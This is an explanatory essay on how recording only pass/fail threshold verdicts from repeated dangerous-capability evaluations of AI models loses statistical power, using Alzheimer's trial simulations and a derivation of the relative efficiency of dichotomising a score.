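# Pass/fail thresholds and continuous scores in repeated dangerous-capability evaluations: what a threshold costs in statistical power

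## Dangerous-capability evaluations, thresholds and statistical power

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping a novice build a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on new models before release, and often during training. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and AI research that a model conducts on its own. The tests range from multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, to trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

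Most of what follows uses an invented example. Suppose a developer has a suite of 200 cyber tasks. Each task gives the model a small network or a piece of software with a flaw, and exploiting the flaw gives access to a short string of text. The model solves the task if it finds and submits the string. Security competitions called capture-the-flag contests work the same way, and evaluators often borrow their challenges. The developer's latest model solves 90 of the 200 tasks, or 45%.

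That 45% is a continuous score, a result that can take many values and that the developer keeps as a number. It depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If elicitation is careless, the score understates what the model can do.

### Why policies draw a line

A developer can't decide from a score of 45% alone whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so safety policies tie those decisions to a level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these policies "if-then commitments". For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. The level of ability in the "if" half is the capability threshold. Regulators also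 use other kinds of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from thresholds on estimated risk and on training compute, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations above which the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

Policies state capability thresholds in words, so someone has to choose a test result to represent the capability threshold, such as solving 50% of the 200 tasks. Choosing this score threshold takes judgement. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a practitioners' guide built around cyber examples, points out that even a model that solves 5% of a suite might or might not be dangerous, depending on which attackers and targets the evaluator has in mind. Once the score threshold is set, the developer can issue a threshold verdict, a yes/no statement of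 whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model that solves 45% of the tasks would get the verdict "not crossed".

There are decent reasons to use a pass/fail threshold. Developers choose among a few actions (release, release with extra safeguards, hold back), so a continuous score must eventually be converted into one of them. A threshold that everyone accepts in advance is also harder to change to suit the results. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold while they are designing the evaluation, since a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over the results. A developer with a finished model and a launch date is badly placed to debate where danger begins. Errors in either direction also do harm. A lax evaluation lets a dangerous model through, and an overly strict one burdens a harmless model and reduces trust in the next warning.

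### What 90 out of 200 establishes

Had the developer written a different 200 tasks of the same sort, the model might have solved 84 of them, or 97. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to language-model testing, gives the formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With *p* for the share solved and *n* for the number of tasks,

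SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here gives a range from about 38% to 52%. If its assumptions hold, the method that produces the interval captures the true value in 95% of its uses over the long run. The 95% describes the method, because any single interval either contains the true value or misses it, so it is wrong to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 38% and 52%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this misreading in its list of 25 common errors.

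The figure of 3.5 points assumes that the tasks are independent draws. If the suite consists of twenty flaws in ten versions each, a model that solves one version will probably solve the others, and the 200 tasks provide much less information than 200 independent tasks would. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

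The other assumption is that the "true" rate covers similar tasks beyond those in the suite. In *New Report* (2026), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The 3.5 points apply to generalised accuracy. If a developer cares only about these 200 tasks, the formula gives an interval that is too wide, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Generalised accuracy is usually what matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation, though, because attackers will not confine themselves to the suite.

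The model scored below the threshold, but the interval extends past 50%, so the data are still compatible with a true rate slightly above the threshold.

The remaining two terms, false-positive rate and statistical power, describe a rule for declaring that an effect exists. Suppose the developer tests a successor model on a fresh set of 200 similar tasks and declares a real difference whenever the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models' scores excludes zero. If the models are equally able, the developer will still declare a difference by chance in about 5% of such comparisons, which is the false-positive rate. Statistical power is the probability of declaring a difference when a real difference of a stated size exists. The size must be stated because a test with excellent power to detect a thirty-point jump can have almost none to detect a two-point one.

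Suppose the successor's true rate is 55%, ten points higher. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The observed gap must exceed roughly 9.8 points to trigger the rule. With a true gap of ten points, this happens only 52% of the time, so the power is 52%. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which in this example would require a true gap of about 14 points.

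Better test design makes smaller differences between models detectable. Miller works through a test of almost the same size, 198 questions, in which both models answer the same questions. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

A developer who runs an underpowered test may find no significant difference and conclude that nothing has changed. Greenland and colleagues warn against this inference because a small study can miss even a large effect. The same mistake that might lead drug researchers to overlook a useful treatment reassures people in a safety evaluation about a model that has become more capable.

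### Dichotomisation, and a patient tested every six months

Dichotomisation means recording only which side of a cut-off a continuous score falls on. Doctors do this routinely when they classify a blood-pressure reading as "hypertensive" or a body-mass index as "overweight". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that such labels help doctors treat patients but object to dichotomising in research, where splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. Dichotomising also makes similar scores on either side of the cut-off look very different. In the cyber suite, a model that solves 98 tasks receives a different verdict from one that solves 102, but the same verdict as one that solves 10.

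Researchers can use a cut-off slightly differently when they follow subjects over time. In a simplified example, a patient in an Alzheimer's drug trial takes a memory test every six months. The test is scored from 0 to 100, and a score below 70 counts as a diagnosis.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 74 | 72 | 69 |

A time-to-event endpoint records when each participant first has a defined event. For this patient, it records only the diagnosis at month 36. A repeated-measures analysis uses every score taken from the same subject over time. This patient has seven scores, which show a decline of about 3.6 points a year.

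Now suppose the trial had stopped at month 30. The time-to-event record would be "no diagnosis by month 30", the same as for a patient who had scored 80 at every visit, even though the repeated scores would already show a fall from 80 to 72. A time-to-event endpoint keeps more than a yes or no, since it preserves the date of the crossing, but it omits how the score changed before then and how close a patient came to the threshold without crossing it.

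Real diagnoses are less consistent than a fixed cutoff of 70. Li, Iddi and colleagues (2019) note in *The relative efficiency of time-to-progression and continuous measures of cognition* that a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment depends on a clinician's judgement and can change between clinicians or visits. In their simulated trials with six-monthly visits, analyses of the repeated scores had roughly twice the power of analyses of time to diagnosis.

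### Three questions for an evaluator

In a repeated version of the cyber example, the developer's last three models solved 32, 60 and 90 of the 200 tasks, or 16%, 30% and 45%. With a score threshold of 50%, the verdict for all three is "not crossed". How useful those verdicts are depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

A pass/fail verdict can answer the yes/no question of whether a model is below a threshold well, but the evaluator has to account for uncertainty. If a model scores 45% against a threshold of 50%, comparing only those two numbers ignores an uncertainty interval that runs up to 52%. If the evaluator sets the rule in advance so that it wrongly clears a dangerous model no more than, say, 5% of the time, the verdict gives the decision-maker most of what they need.

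Developers routinely ask whether a new model is more capable than the last one. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model with one already judged safe, and a new model that is clearly weaker may need no deeper testing. Here, the scores show a clear difference: the latest model leads its predecessor by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. The pass/fail verdicts do not show this difference because both models fell on the same side of the threshold.

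A test large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below a threshold may be too small to detect a change in that rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the calculation for red-teaming, in which testers use adversarial prompts to try to draw harmful output from a model. If a model gives no harmful response to 299 independent prompts, the tester can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more, with less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at that rate. Detecting that a new model has halved the rate, from 1% to 0.5%, would take around 4,700 prompts per model for 80% power, by the arithmetic of the ten-point example above.

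Predicting when a future model will cross the threshold requires knowing how far current models are from it and how fast scores are changing. Three verdicts of "not crossed" are consistent with scores that rise from 16% to 45%, stay at 45%, or fall. The scores at least distinguish these cases. In the rising series, after gains of 14 and 15 points, the latest model is 5 points below the threshold, and a sensible developer would start preparing safeguards. Gekker and colleagues therefore see value in scoring that shows how close a model is to the threshold as well as whether it has passed.

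Keeping the scores makes such a projection possible but doesn't make it reliable. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating forecasts of capability as indicative only, and it adds that near a threshold even a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress towards danger.

### Deciding by a threshold and recording only the verdict

The loss of statistical power comes from keeping only the verdict, not from using a threshold to make a decision. Suppose two developers test the 45% model, compare its score and uncertainty with the same 50% threshold, and take the same action. One keeps the score and the result on each task, while the other records only "not crossed" and deletes the rest. When the next model arrives, the second developer has only that verdict to use in comparing the two models or fitting a trend.

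Comparing a full score with a threshold to make a decision is different from keeping only the verdict and using it as data. Medical statisticians make the same distinction in the 2012 commentary on the *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers. They accept that decisions require categories but hold that statistical analysis does not. For example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, but a researcher who later studies a thousand such patients can use the measurements themselves.

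The Alzheimer's result concerns the second activity, using threshold crossings as data. It is far from obvious that the result transfers to AI, because a trial follows hundreds of patients over many visits to detect a drug's effect, while a developer has a handful of models and often wants to know about only the newest. How much statistical power does a developer lose by reducing a series of dangerous-capability evaluations to threshold verdicts, and for which of the three questions does the loss matter?

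## What Alzheimer's trial simulations show about continuous and time-to-event endpoints

Alzheimer's disease begins years before symptoms appear. In this preclinical phase, a brain scan or spinal fluid test shows abnormal levels of the protein amyloid beta, but the person still thinks and remembers normally. Drug developers run trials at this stage because they hope early treatment will slow the disease more than later treatment does. People at this stage decline slowly, so a trial needs many participants and several years. The choice of endpoint has a large effect on both the number of participants and the length of the trial.

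Trial designers mostly choose between repeated cognitive scores and the time to a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia. A real trial is a poor way to compare the sensitivity of these endpoints, because when one shows no difference, researchers can't tell whether the drug failed or the endpoint missed its effect. Li and colleagues instead simulated trials, which let them set the drug's effect and count how often each analysis detected it.

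### From 163 volunteers to simulated trials

Li and colleagues based their simulations on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), an observational study that tests volunteers repeatedly over many years. They selected the 163 people who had abnormal amyloid but no cognitive impairment when they joined. Over a median follow-up of four years, 39 of them (24%) progressed to mild cognitive impairment.

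Each volunteer had scores on seven measures. Four of them make up the Preclinical Alzheimer's Cognitive Composite (PACC), the continuous score in the simulated trials. These four are recalling a word list after a delay, recalling a short story, a timed task of joining numbers and letters in order, and the Mini-Mental State Examination, a general screening test. The other three measures were a test of naming as many animals as possible and two ratings of how well the person copes with daily life.

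To generate new patients, the researchers first needed a description of how real ones change. They used a joint mixed-effects model:

*y*<sub>ijk</sub> = **x**<sub>ijk</sub>**β**<sub>k</sub> + *b*<sub>0ik</sub> + *b*<sub>1ik</sub>*t*<sub>ijk</sub> + *ε*<sub>ijk</sub>

Here *y* is the score of person *i* at visit *j* on measure *k*. The **β** term gives the average score for someone of that age and genotype at that time. The two *b* terms are how far the person's starting score and rate of decline differ from the average, and *ε* is random variation, such as from a good or bad day. The model is "joint" because a person's starting levels and slopes on the seven measures are correlated. For example, a simulated patient who quickly gets worse at recalling word lists will tend to get worse at recalling the short story too.

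Li and colleagues fitted one version of the model to the 39 people who progressed and another to the 124 who didn't. On the timed joining task, the progressors worsened by about 0.35 standardised units a year and the others by about 0.02. With so few progressors, some of the estimates were very imprecise. For the yearly change in their Mini-Mental State score, the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from −3.9 to 4.0.

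The simulated patients now had scores but no diagnoses. To supply the diagnoses, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the answers of 500 decision trees by majority vote, to reproduce the ADNI clinicians' judgements from the seven measures plus age and education. Its diagnoses matched the clinicians' in 93.8% of cases not used in training. The baseline for comparison is high, because only 24% of the volunteers ever progressed. Diagnosing everyone as "normal" would therefore be right for 76% of the people, and probably for a larger share of the visits. The forest relied most on the story recall and the two ratings of daily life. Since those ratings are not part of the PACC, the simulated diagnosis contained some information that the continuous score lacked.

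For each simulated trial, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 patients, assigned half to the drug and half to placebo, and generated scores on all seven measures at six-month intervals. In the drug group, every measure worsened 20%, 30% or 40% more slowly than under placebo, depending on the trial. The forest classified each patient from these scores, and an "impaired" classification counted as the event. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each effect size and another 1,000 in which the drug had no effect, then repeated the whole set with 1,500 patients per trial.

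### Power under four analyses

They analysed every trial in four ways. The Cox proportional hazards model, the standard tool for time-to-event endpoints, compares how quickly new diagnoses occur among the people in each group who don't yet have one. It expresses the comparison as a hazard ratio, where 0.7 means that people on the drug receive diagnoses at 70% of the rate in the placebo group.

The remaining three analyses used the repeated PACC scores. The categorical-time model estimates a separate average for each group at each visit, with no assumption about the shape of the decline. Its test compares the groups at the last visit, after 4.5 years. The linear-trend model fits a straight line to each group, and the quadratic model fits a curve.

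This is the share of simulated trials with 1,000 patients in which each analysis found a statistically significant difference:

| Slowing of decline | Time to diagnosis (Cox) | Scores, categorical time | Scores, quadratic trend | Scores, linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 32% | 79% | 86% | 96% |
| 40% | 50% | 97% | 98% | 100% |

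The row for "none" gives false-positive rates, which should be about 5%. In every other row, time to diagnosis has the lowest power. If a drug slowed decline by 30%, a sponsor who relied on time to diagnosis would miss the effect in two trials out of three, while one who compared scores visit by visit would miss it in about one out of five.

The headline claim that continuous scores double the power comes from comparing the Cox column with the categorical-time column. The linear-trend model did better still, but it had an advantage because it assumed nearly the same shape as the simulated data. In Li and colleagues' mixed-effects model, each patient follows a straight line (on a standardised scale), whereas real decline may speed up as diagnosis approaches. The categorical-time model is the fairer comparison because it doesn't assume a straight line.

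### Why "double the power" is not a constant

The ratio of two analyses' powers is an awkward measure of one's advantage over the other, because power can't exceed 100%. If one analysis already detects the effect in every trial, a better one can't have higher power. When the effect is tiny, every analysis has a power of about 5%, so the ratio approaches one. It is more useful for a trial planner to know how many participants each analysis needs, which can be calculated from the table with a little algebra.

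Suppose the true effect is *δ* and the standard error of its estimate is *σ*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of participants. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To a close approximation,

power = Φ(*δ*√*n*/*σ* − 1.96),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Write *z*<sub>power</sub> for the value at which Φ equals the power. It is 0 for a power of 50% and 0.84 for a power of 80%, and it is negative below 50%. Then

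*n* = (*σ*/*δ*)² × (1.96 + *z*<sub>power</sub>)².

When two analyses use the same simulated trials, *n* is the same for both and only *δ*/*σ*, the signal relative to the noise, differs. The ratio of the sample sizes they would need to reach equal power, known as the relative efficiency, is therefore

[(1.96 + *z*<sub>scores</sub>)/(1.96 + *z*<sub>events</sub>)]².

For the 30% effect, a power of 79.4% corresponds to *z* = 0.82 and a power of 32.2% to *z* = −0.46. The ratio is (2.78/1.50)², or about 3.4. Applying the same conversion to all of the results for the Cox and categorical-time models gives:

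| Patients | Slowing of decline | Power, events | Power, scores | Ratio of powers | Ratio of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 19% | 40% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 32% | 79% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 97% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,500 | 20% | 26% | 56% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,500 | 30% | 45% | 93% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,500 | 40% | 65% | 100% | 1.5 | – |

For a given effect, the ratio of sample sizes is the same with 1,000 patients as with 1,500, as expected if it depends on the two analyses and not on the particular trial. The ratio of powers varies. It drops to 1.5 in the last row, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that scores "consistently" gave at least twice the power. In that row, the score analysis found the effect in all 1,000 trials, so the conversion fails because no finite *z* corresponds to a power of 100%.

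To detect a 30% slowing with 80% power, a trial that compared scores would need about 1,000 participants, while one that waited for diagnoses would need about 3,500, or about 3.5 times as many.

### Follow-up, error rates and dropout

Three features of the simulation affect these ratios, and they don't all push the same way.

The Cox analysis had more data than the score analyses. Li and colleagues assumed that recruitment takes four years and that everyone stays in the trial until the last recruit reaches 4.5 years, an arrangement called a common close. About half of the patients therefore contributed more than 4.5 years of follow-up to the Cox model, some up to eight. The score analyses stopped at 4.5 years for every patient, so equal follow-up would have widened the gap between the two methods.

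The categorical-time model was also too strict. When the drug did nothing, it produced false positives in only 2.1% of trials, so in effect an estimate had to be about 2.31 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. Using 2.31 in the formula for that model alone raises the sample-size ratios to about 3.7, 4.4 and 4.6. The ratios also become more similar, which suggests that much of the increase from 2.6 to 3.9 came from the strict test and not from a real dependence on effect size.

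Dropout, by contrast, raised power in the simulated trials. In the drug group, 10% left after six months because they couldn't tolerate the treatment. After a year, 15% of the placebo group and 8% of patients on an effective drug left because they felt no benefit. Another 5% of each group left at random each year. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis as if nobody had left, power fell from 79% to 67% for the categorical-time model and from 32% to 27% for Cox at the 30% effect. Losing patients normally reduces power, but here it also biased the estimates, because people whom the drug didn't help dropped out and the model then treated them as if they had gone on to do as well as the treated patients who stayed. This inflated the estimated effect by about 30% in the categorical-time model and 22% in the Cox model. With complete data the ratios of sample sizes are 2.2, 3.1 and 3.4, so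 a modest part of the published advantage came from the bias introduced by dropout.

None of these corrections reverses the result. In this simulation, trials that relied on diagnoses needed between two and five times as many participants as trials that compared scores.

### Time to threshold in theory

Michael Donohue, the senior author of the 2019 study, had published the general argument with colleagues in 2011. They derived an inflation factor, the number by which a planner must multiply the sample size when switching from comparing rates of change in a continuous measure to comparing the times at which that measure crosses a threshold. Li and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that, under general conditions, comparing rates is effectively always more powerful. Simulations of people progressing from mild cognitive impairment to dementia supported this.

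The inflation factor depends on defining the event as the measured score crossing a threshold. Under that definition, the direction of the result is unsurprising, because the scores determine the crossing date and also contain information that the date leaves out. A sensible analysis of the scores should do at least as well as an analysis of the dates, but a poorly chosen one, such as fitting a straight line to a sharp bend, can still waste the extra information.

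Zucker, Manor and Gubman (2012), in *Power comparison of summary measure, mixed model, and survival analysis methods*, used a "random line" model, in which every patient follows a straight line with its own starting level and slope. They found that using the crossing date instead of the continuous score caused a moderate to dramatic loss of efficiency, depending on where the threshold lay. For example, if the threshold is so far from the patients' starting scores that only one in twenty crosses it during the trial, the comparison rests on those few patients, and the rest contribute little more than the fact that they didn't cross.

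Zucker and colleagues also tried an optimally weighted version of the log-rank test, the usual test for comparing event times between two groups. Weighting lets some events count for more than others, and they hoped it might recover some of the lost power, but the gain was minimal. Converting scores to event times had already discarded information that a better test could not recover.

### A simulation with the opposite result

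The evidence so far all favours scores, but Caputo, Racine and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rationale for the selection of dual primary endpoints in prevention studies*. Their team, mostly at the drug company Novartis, was planning Generation Study 1, a trial in people aged 60 to 75 who had no cognitive impairment but carried two copies of *APOE4*, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The trial used its own cognitive composite score, the APCC, and its event was a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment or dementia due to Alzheimer's that held at two consecutive visits.

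They had far more data than Li and colleagues. Their model of diagnosis times drew on 9,900 people from American cohort studies, of whom 2,076 progressed. They built the simulation in this order:

1. They fitted a curve for the time until diagnosis, given a person's age, genotype, education and initial score.
2. They drew a diagnosis time for each simulated patient. The drug entered at this point, by lowering the hazard of diagnosis.
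3. They classified patients as progressors if the diagnosis fell within eight years, and as non-progressors or late progressors otherwise.
4. They generated APCC scores every six months. Progressors followed a curve that steepened as their diagnosis approached, and everyone else followed a nearly flat line.

For each hazard ratio, they then sampled 1,000 trials from the pool of simulated patients. Each trial had 650 participants, three on the drug for every two on placebo, with five years of follow-up and no dropout. They used a log-rank test to compare diagnoses and a *t*-test to compare the change in APCC between the start and year five. The last column below uses the earlier conversion, this time to show how many times as many participants the *scores* would need.

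| Hazard ratio | Power, time to diagnosis | Power, APCC change | Ratio of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 96% | 80% | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 88% | 65% | 1.8 |
| 0.67 | 84% | 58% | 1.9 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 53% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 58% | 34% | 2.0 |

At a hazard ratio of 0.67, the value the planners focused on, the events gave 84% power and the scores 58%.

Two numbers explain most of this. One is the count of events. In a log-rank test, power depends almost entirely on how many events occur, and the number required is approximately

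*d* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>power</sub>)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)(ln HR)²],

where *q* is the share of participants on the drug, HR is the hazard ratio and *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is the cut-off for the test, 1.96 at the 5% level. Caputo and colleagues planned to run this test at the 4% level, where the cut-off is 2.05, and calculated that 80% power at a hazard ratio of 0.67 would take 218 events. In their simulated population, about 40% of people on placebo and 29% on the drug received a diagnosis within five years. For 260 people on placebo and 390 on the drug, that comes to 104 plus 114 diagnoses, or 218. They had chosen a high-risk group and restricted the number of younger participants, so the trial had plenty of events. Li and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that only 24% of their patients were progressors at all.

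A one-third reduction in the hazard of diagnosis shifted the average APCC change by only 0.19 standard deviations. Most of the simulated patients weren't progressing, so their scores stayed roughly flat with or without the drug. Any difference in the averages had to come from the minority whose progression the drug prevented or delayed, and variation among the other patients obscured it.

Caputo and colleagues also used a fairly simple analysis of the scores, a *t*-test on the change from the start to year five. This test uses only two of the eleven scores that each patient would have by then. With no dropout, a categorical-time model that compares the groups at the last visit might not have done much better, but a model of the whole trend could have used the nine visits in between. They therefore compared a good analysis of events with a simple analysis of scores, and their results can't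 show how a stronger repeated-measures analysis would have performed on the same data.

### Why the two simulations disagree

Caputo and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from the order in which each study simulated its data. Li and colleagues generated scores first and derived diagnoses from them, which implicitly favours the scores, while Caputo and colleagues implicitly favoured the events by generating diagnosis times first and deriving scores from those.

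In a simulation like Li and colleagues', the computer draws the seven memory scores of the patient from the earlier example, and those scores determine the diagnosis at month 36. The drug acts on the slope of the scores. An analyst who has all seven scores therefore learns nothing more from the diagnosis about whether the patient took the drug.

In Caputo and colleagues' kind of simulation, the computer first draws a patient's diagnosis date, such as month 36, and then generates seven noisy scores around a curve that bends down towards that date. The drug acts on the date and affects the scores only through it, so once an analyst has the date, the scores add nothing about the drug. Scores could still help with patients whose diagnosis would have come after the trial ended, since their scores may already be falling. In each case, the endpoint closer to where the simulated drug acted kept more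 of the drug's effect, and the endpoint derived from it picked up noise or lost detail.

Damage in the brain lowers test scores and also leads, through a clinician's judgement, to a diagnosis, so neither order describes the disease. A more neutral simulation would generate the underlying damage first and then both the scores and the diagnosis from it, each with its own errors. The better endpoint would be whichever tracked the damage more closely, and researchers would have to measure which one does.

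Hendrix (2011) wrote in *Requiring an amyloid-β1-42 biomarker may improve the efficiency of a study* that the most important principle of simulation studies is that their results reflect the assumptions that went into them. Hendrix was discussing an earlier set of Alzheimer's simulations, which made the size of the drug's effect depend on the ratio between a score's average decline and its standard deviation.

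Caputo and colleagues suspected that Li and colleagues had understated the power of the Cox analysis. They entered the same sample size, dropout pattern and rate of progression into a standard sample-size program and obtained a power of 22%, 46% and 73% for effects of 20%, 30% and 40%, compared with the 19%, 32% and 50% that Li and colleagues had reported.

The discrepancy may arise partly because "a 30% effect" can refer to different quantities. Li and colleagues slowed the decline in scores by 30%, which need not have cut the rate of diagnosis by 30%. Their random forest also made some wrong diagnoses, and those that would have occurred with or without the drug dilute the difference between the groups. A sample-size program that takes a hazard ratio as its input would account for neither problem.

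If the recalculated figures are right, the advantage of continuous scores shrinks from about threefold to about twofold, but the original finding still holds. Compared with the categorical-time model at the same power, the recalculated figures give sample-size ratios of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.2.

A more serious doubt concerns the PACC itself. Caputo and colleagues note that its good performance in the ADNI data did not recur in the larger cohorts they examined. They also cite Insel and colleagues, who followed 1,120 people with abnormal amyloid and estimated that a four-year trial would need 2,000 people per group to detect a 25% slowing in PACC decline with 80% power. Li and colleagues' results imply that a 4.5-year trial would need roughly 1,500 people in total for an effect of that size. If Insel and colleagues' estimate is closer to the truth, the data from the 163 volunteers overstated how well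 the PACC detects a drug's effect.

The populations differed too. Everyone in Li and colleagues' sample had abnormal amyloid. Caputo and colleagues selected participants by age and genotype without knowing who had amyloid, so their sample probably included more people who were not yet declining. They concede that a cognitive composite may do better among people whose disease is further along.

Together, the two papers suggest that the more powerful endpoint depends on how the event relates to the scores. When researchers compute the event from the same scores they would otherwise analyse, keeping the scores should give more power, and the argument for this doesn't depend on either simulation. The event can do better when it contains information that the scores lack, or when the scores reflect it noisily. An AI developer's threshold verdict is an example of the first case because the developer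 computes it from the score, though successive models may not otherwise resemble Li and colleagues' patients.

### The case for a meaningful event

Trial sponsors have not settled on one endpoint. Li and colleagues found that most preclinical Alzheimer's trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, used a continuous primary outcome, and at least one used time to mild cognitive impairment. Two large trials that started after their review was under way differ in the same way. AHEAD 3-45, which tests the antibody lecanemab, measures change on a version of the PACC in its larger arm. Eli Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which tests the antibody donanemab in people without symptoms, measures time to clinical progression on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale that a clinician completes after interviewing the participant and someone who knows them.

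Time-to-event endpoints usually reduce statistical power, but a sponsor may still choose one, mainly because patients and regulators care about the events. Delaying the onset of impairment is clearly valuable, whereas few people could say how much a gain of 0.2 points on a cognitive composite matters. Caputo and colleagues add that a central committee can standardise the diagnosis, and that a sponsor can keep observing early recruits until the planned analysis date, which adds events without delaying the result.

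*Validating Trend-Based End Points for Neuroprotection Trials in Glaucoma*, a study of eye-disease trials, also argues that a continuous endpoint can be harder to interpret than an event. Suppose a trial reports that a drug slows vision loss and that the difference is statistically significant. A regulator is unlikely to accept a difference of any size, but if the minimum is set at, say, 0.25 decibels of sensitivity a year, it is unclear whether only the estimate must exceed it or the whole confidence interval must. A reduction in the risk of a well-defined event avoids that ambiguity.

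Li and colleagues accept that for one patient, passing from normal cognition to impairment means more than losing a point on a test. But they argue that a trial's result is a hazard ratio comparing groups of patients, and someone still has to decide whether a hazard ratio of 0.8 is large enough to matter. This seems right, but the event still has some advantage, since a doctor can translate a hazard ratio into diagnoses delayed or avoided more easily than a difference in PACC scores.

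They also argue that the diagnosis adds little to the tests, because an algorithm could reproduce it from the scores with 93.8% accuracy. This argument is weaker, since part of that accuracy comes from most people being unimpaired, and two of the three measures most important to the algorithm's predictions are outside the PACC. The figure shows that a broad set of assessments can substitute for the clinician's diagnosis, but not that the PACC can.

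Sponsors can also use both endpoints. Generation Study 1 had two primary endpoints, and success on either would count as success for the trial. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, Caputo and colleagues tested diagnoses at the 4% level and scores at the 1% level. In their simulations at a hazard ratio of 0.67, this gave 82% power, compared with 84% for diagnoses alone. That is a small loss of power for protection against having chosen the wrong endpoint, and both American and European regulators accepted the approach.

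Another option is to report the event but estimate it from the scores. In many cancer trials, for example, a patient's disease counts as having progressed if a tumour grows past a set size, and the usual analysis records only the date of progression. Lin and Wason (2020), in *Efficient analysis of time-to-event endpoints when the event involves a continuous variable*, model the continuous measurements together with the yes/no parts of the definition to estimate how long patients go without progression. This estimate is more precise than one based on the dates alone. The glaucoma study similarly fits a trend to each group and uses it to calculate when patients would reach a defined loss of vision, but this assumes that the trend is a straight line.

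## Calculating what a cut-off costs

The Alzheimer's simulations needed many assumptions to estimate how much statistical power is lost by waiting for a diagnosis. When the event is only a score on one side of a threshold, a page of algebra is enough to calculate the loss.

### Cutting each observation

In a hypothetical trial, *n* patients take a drug, *n* take a placebo, and each takes one memory test at the end. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation, and the drug raises the average score by a small amount *δ*. Scores are measured in standard deviations to keep the algebra short, so if the standard deviation is 10 points, a gain of 2 points is *δ* = 0.2.

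An analyst who keeps the scores compares two averages. The difference between them has a standard error of √(2/*n*), so the drug's effect amounts to

*δ*√(*n*/2) standard errors.

Now suppose the analyst records only whether each patient scored above a cut-off, which lies *c* standard deviations above the placebo average. As before, Φ(*c*) is the share of a normal distribution that falls below *c*, so the share of the placebo group that passes is 1 − Φ(*c*). The height of the bell curve at *c* is φ(*c*) = e<sup>−*c*²/2</sup>/√(2π).

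The drug moves the whole curve to the right by *δ*. This carries a thin slice of patients over the line, namely those who would otherwise have fallen just short. The slice is *δ* wide and about φ(*c*) high, so the pass rate rises by about *δ*φ(*c*). The difference between two pass rates has a standard error of about √(2Φ(*c*)[1 − Φ(*c*)]/*n*), by the formula for a proportion that gave the 3.5 points for the cyber suite. The effect now amounts to

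*δ*φ(*c*)√(*n*/2) / √(Φ(*c*)[1 − Φ(*c*)]) standard errors.

As in the conversion for the Alzheimer's trials, the relative efficiency is the square of the ratio between the two numbers of standard errors. Dividing the pass/fail expression by the one for averages cancels both *δ* and *n*:

relative efficiency = φ(*c*)² / (Φ(*c*)[1 − Φ(*c*)]).

An efficiency of 0.64 means that 64 patients analysed by score provide as much information about the drug as 100 analysed by pass or fail.

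| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean | Patients above it | Relative efficiency | Sample needed, compared with keeping the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.27 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 2% | 0.13 | 7.6 times |

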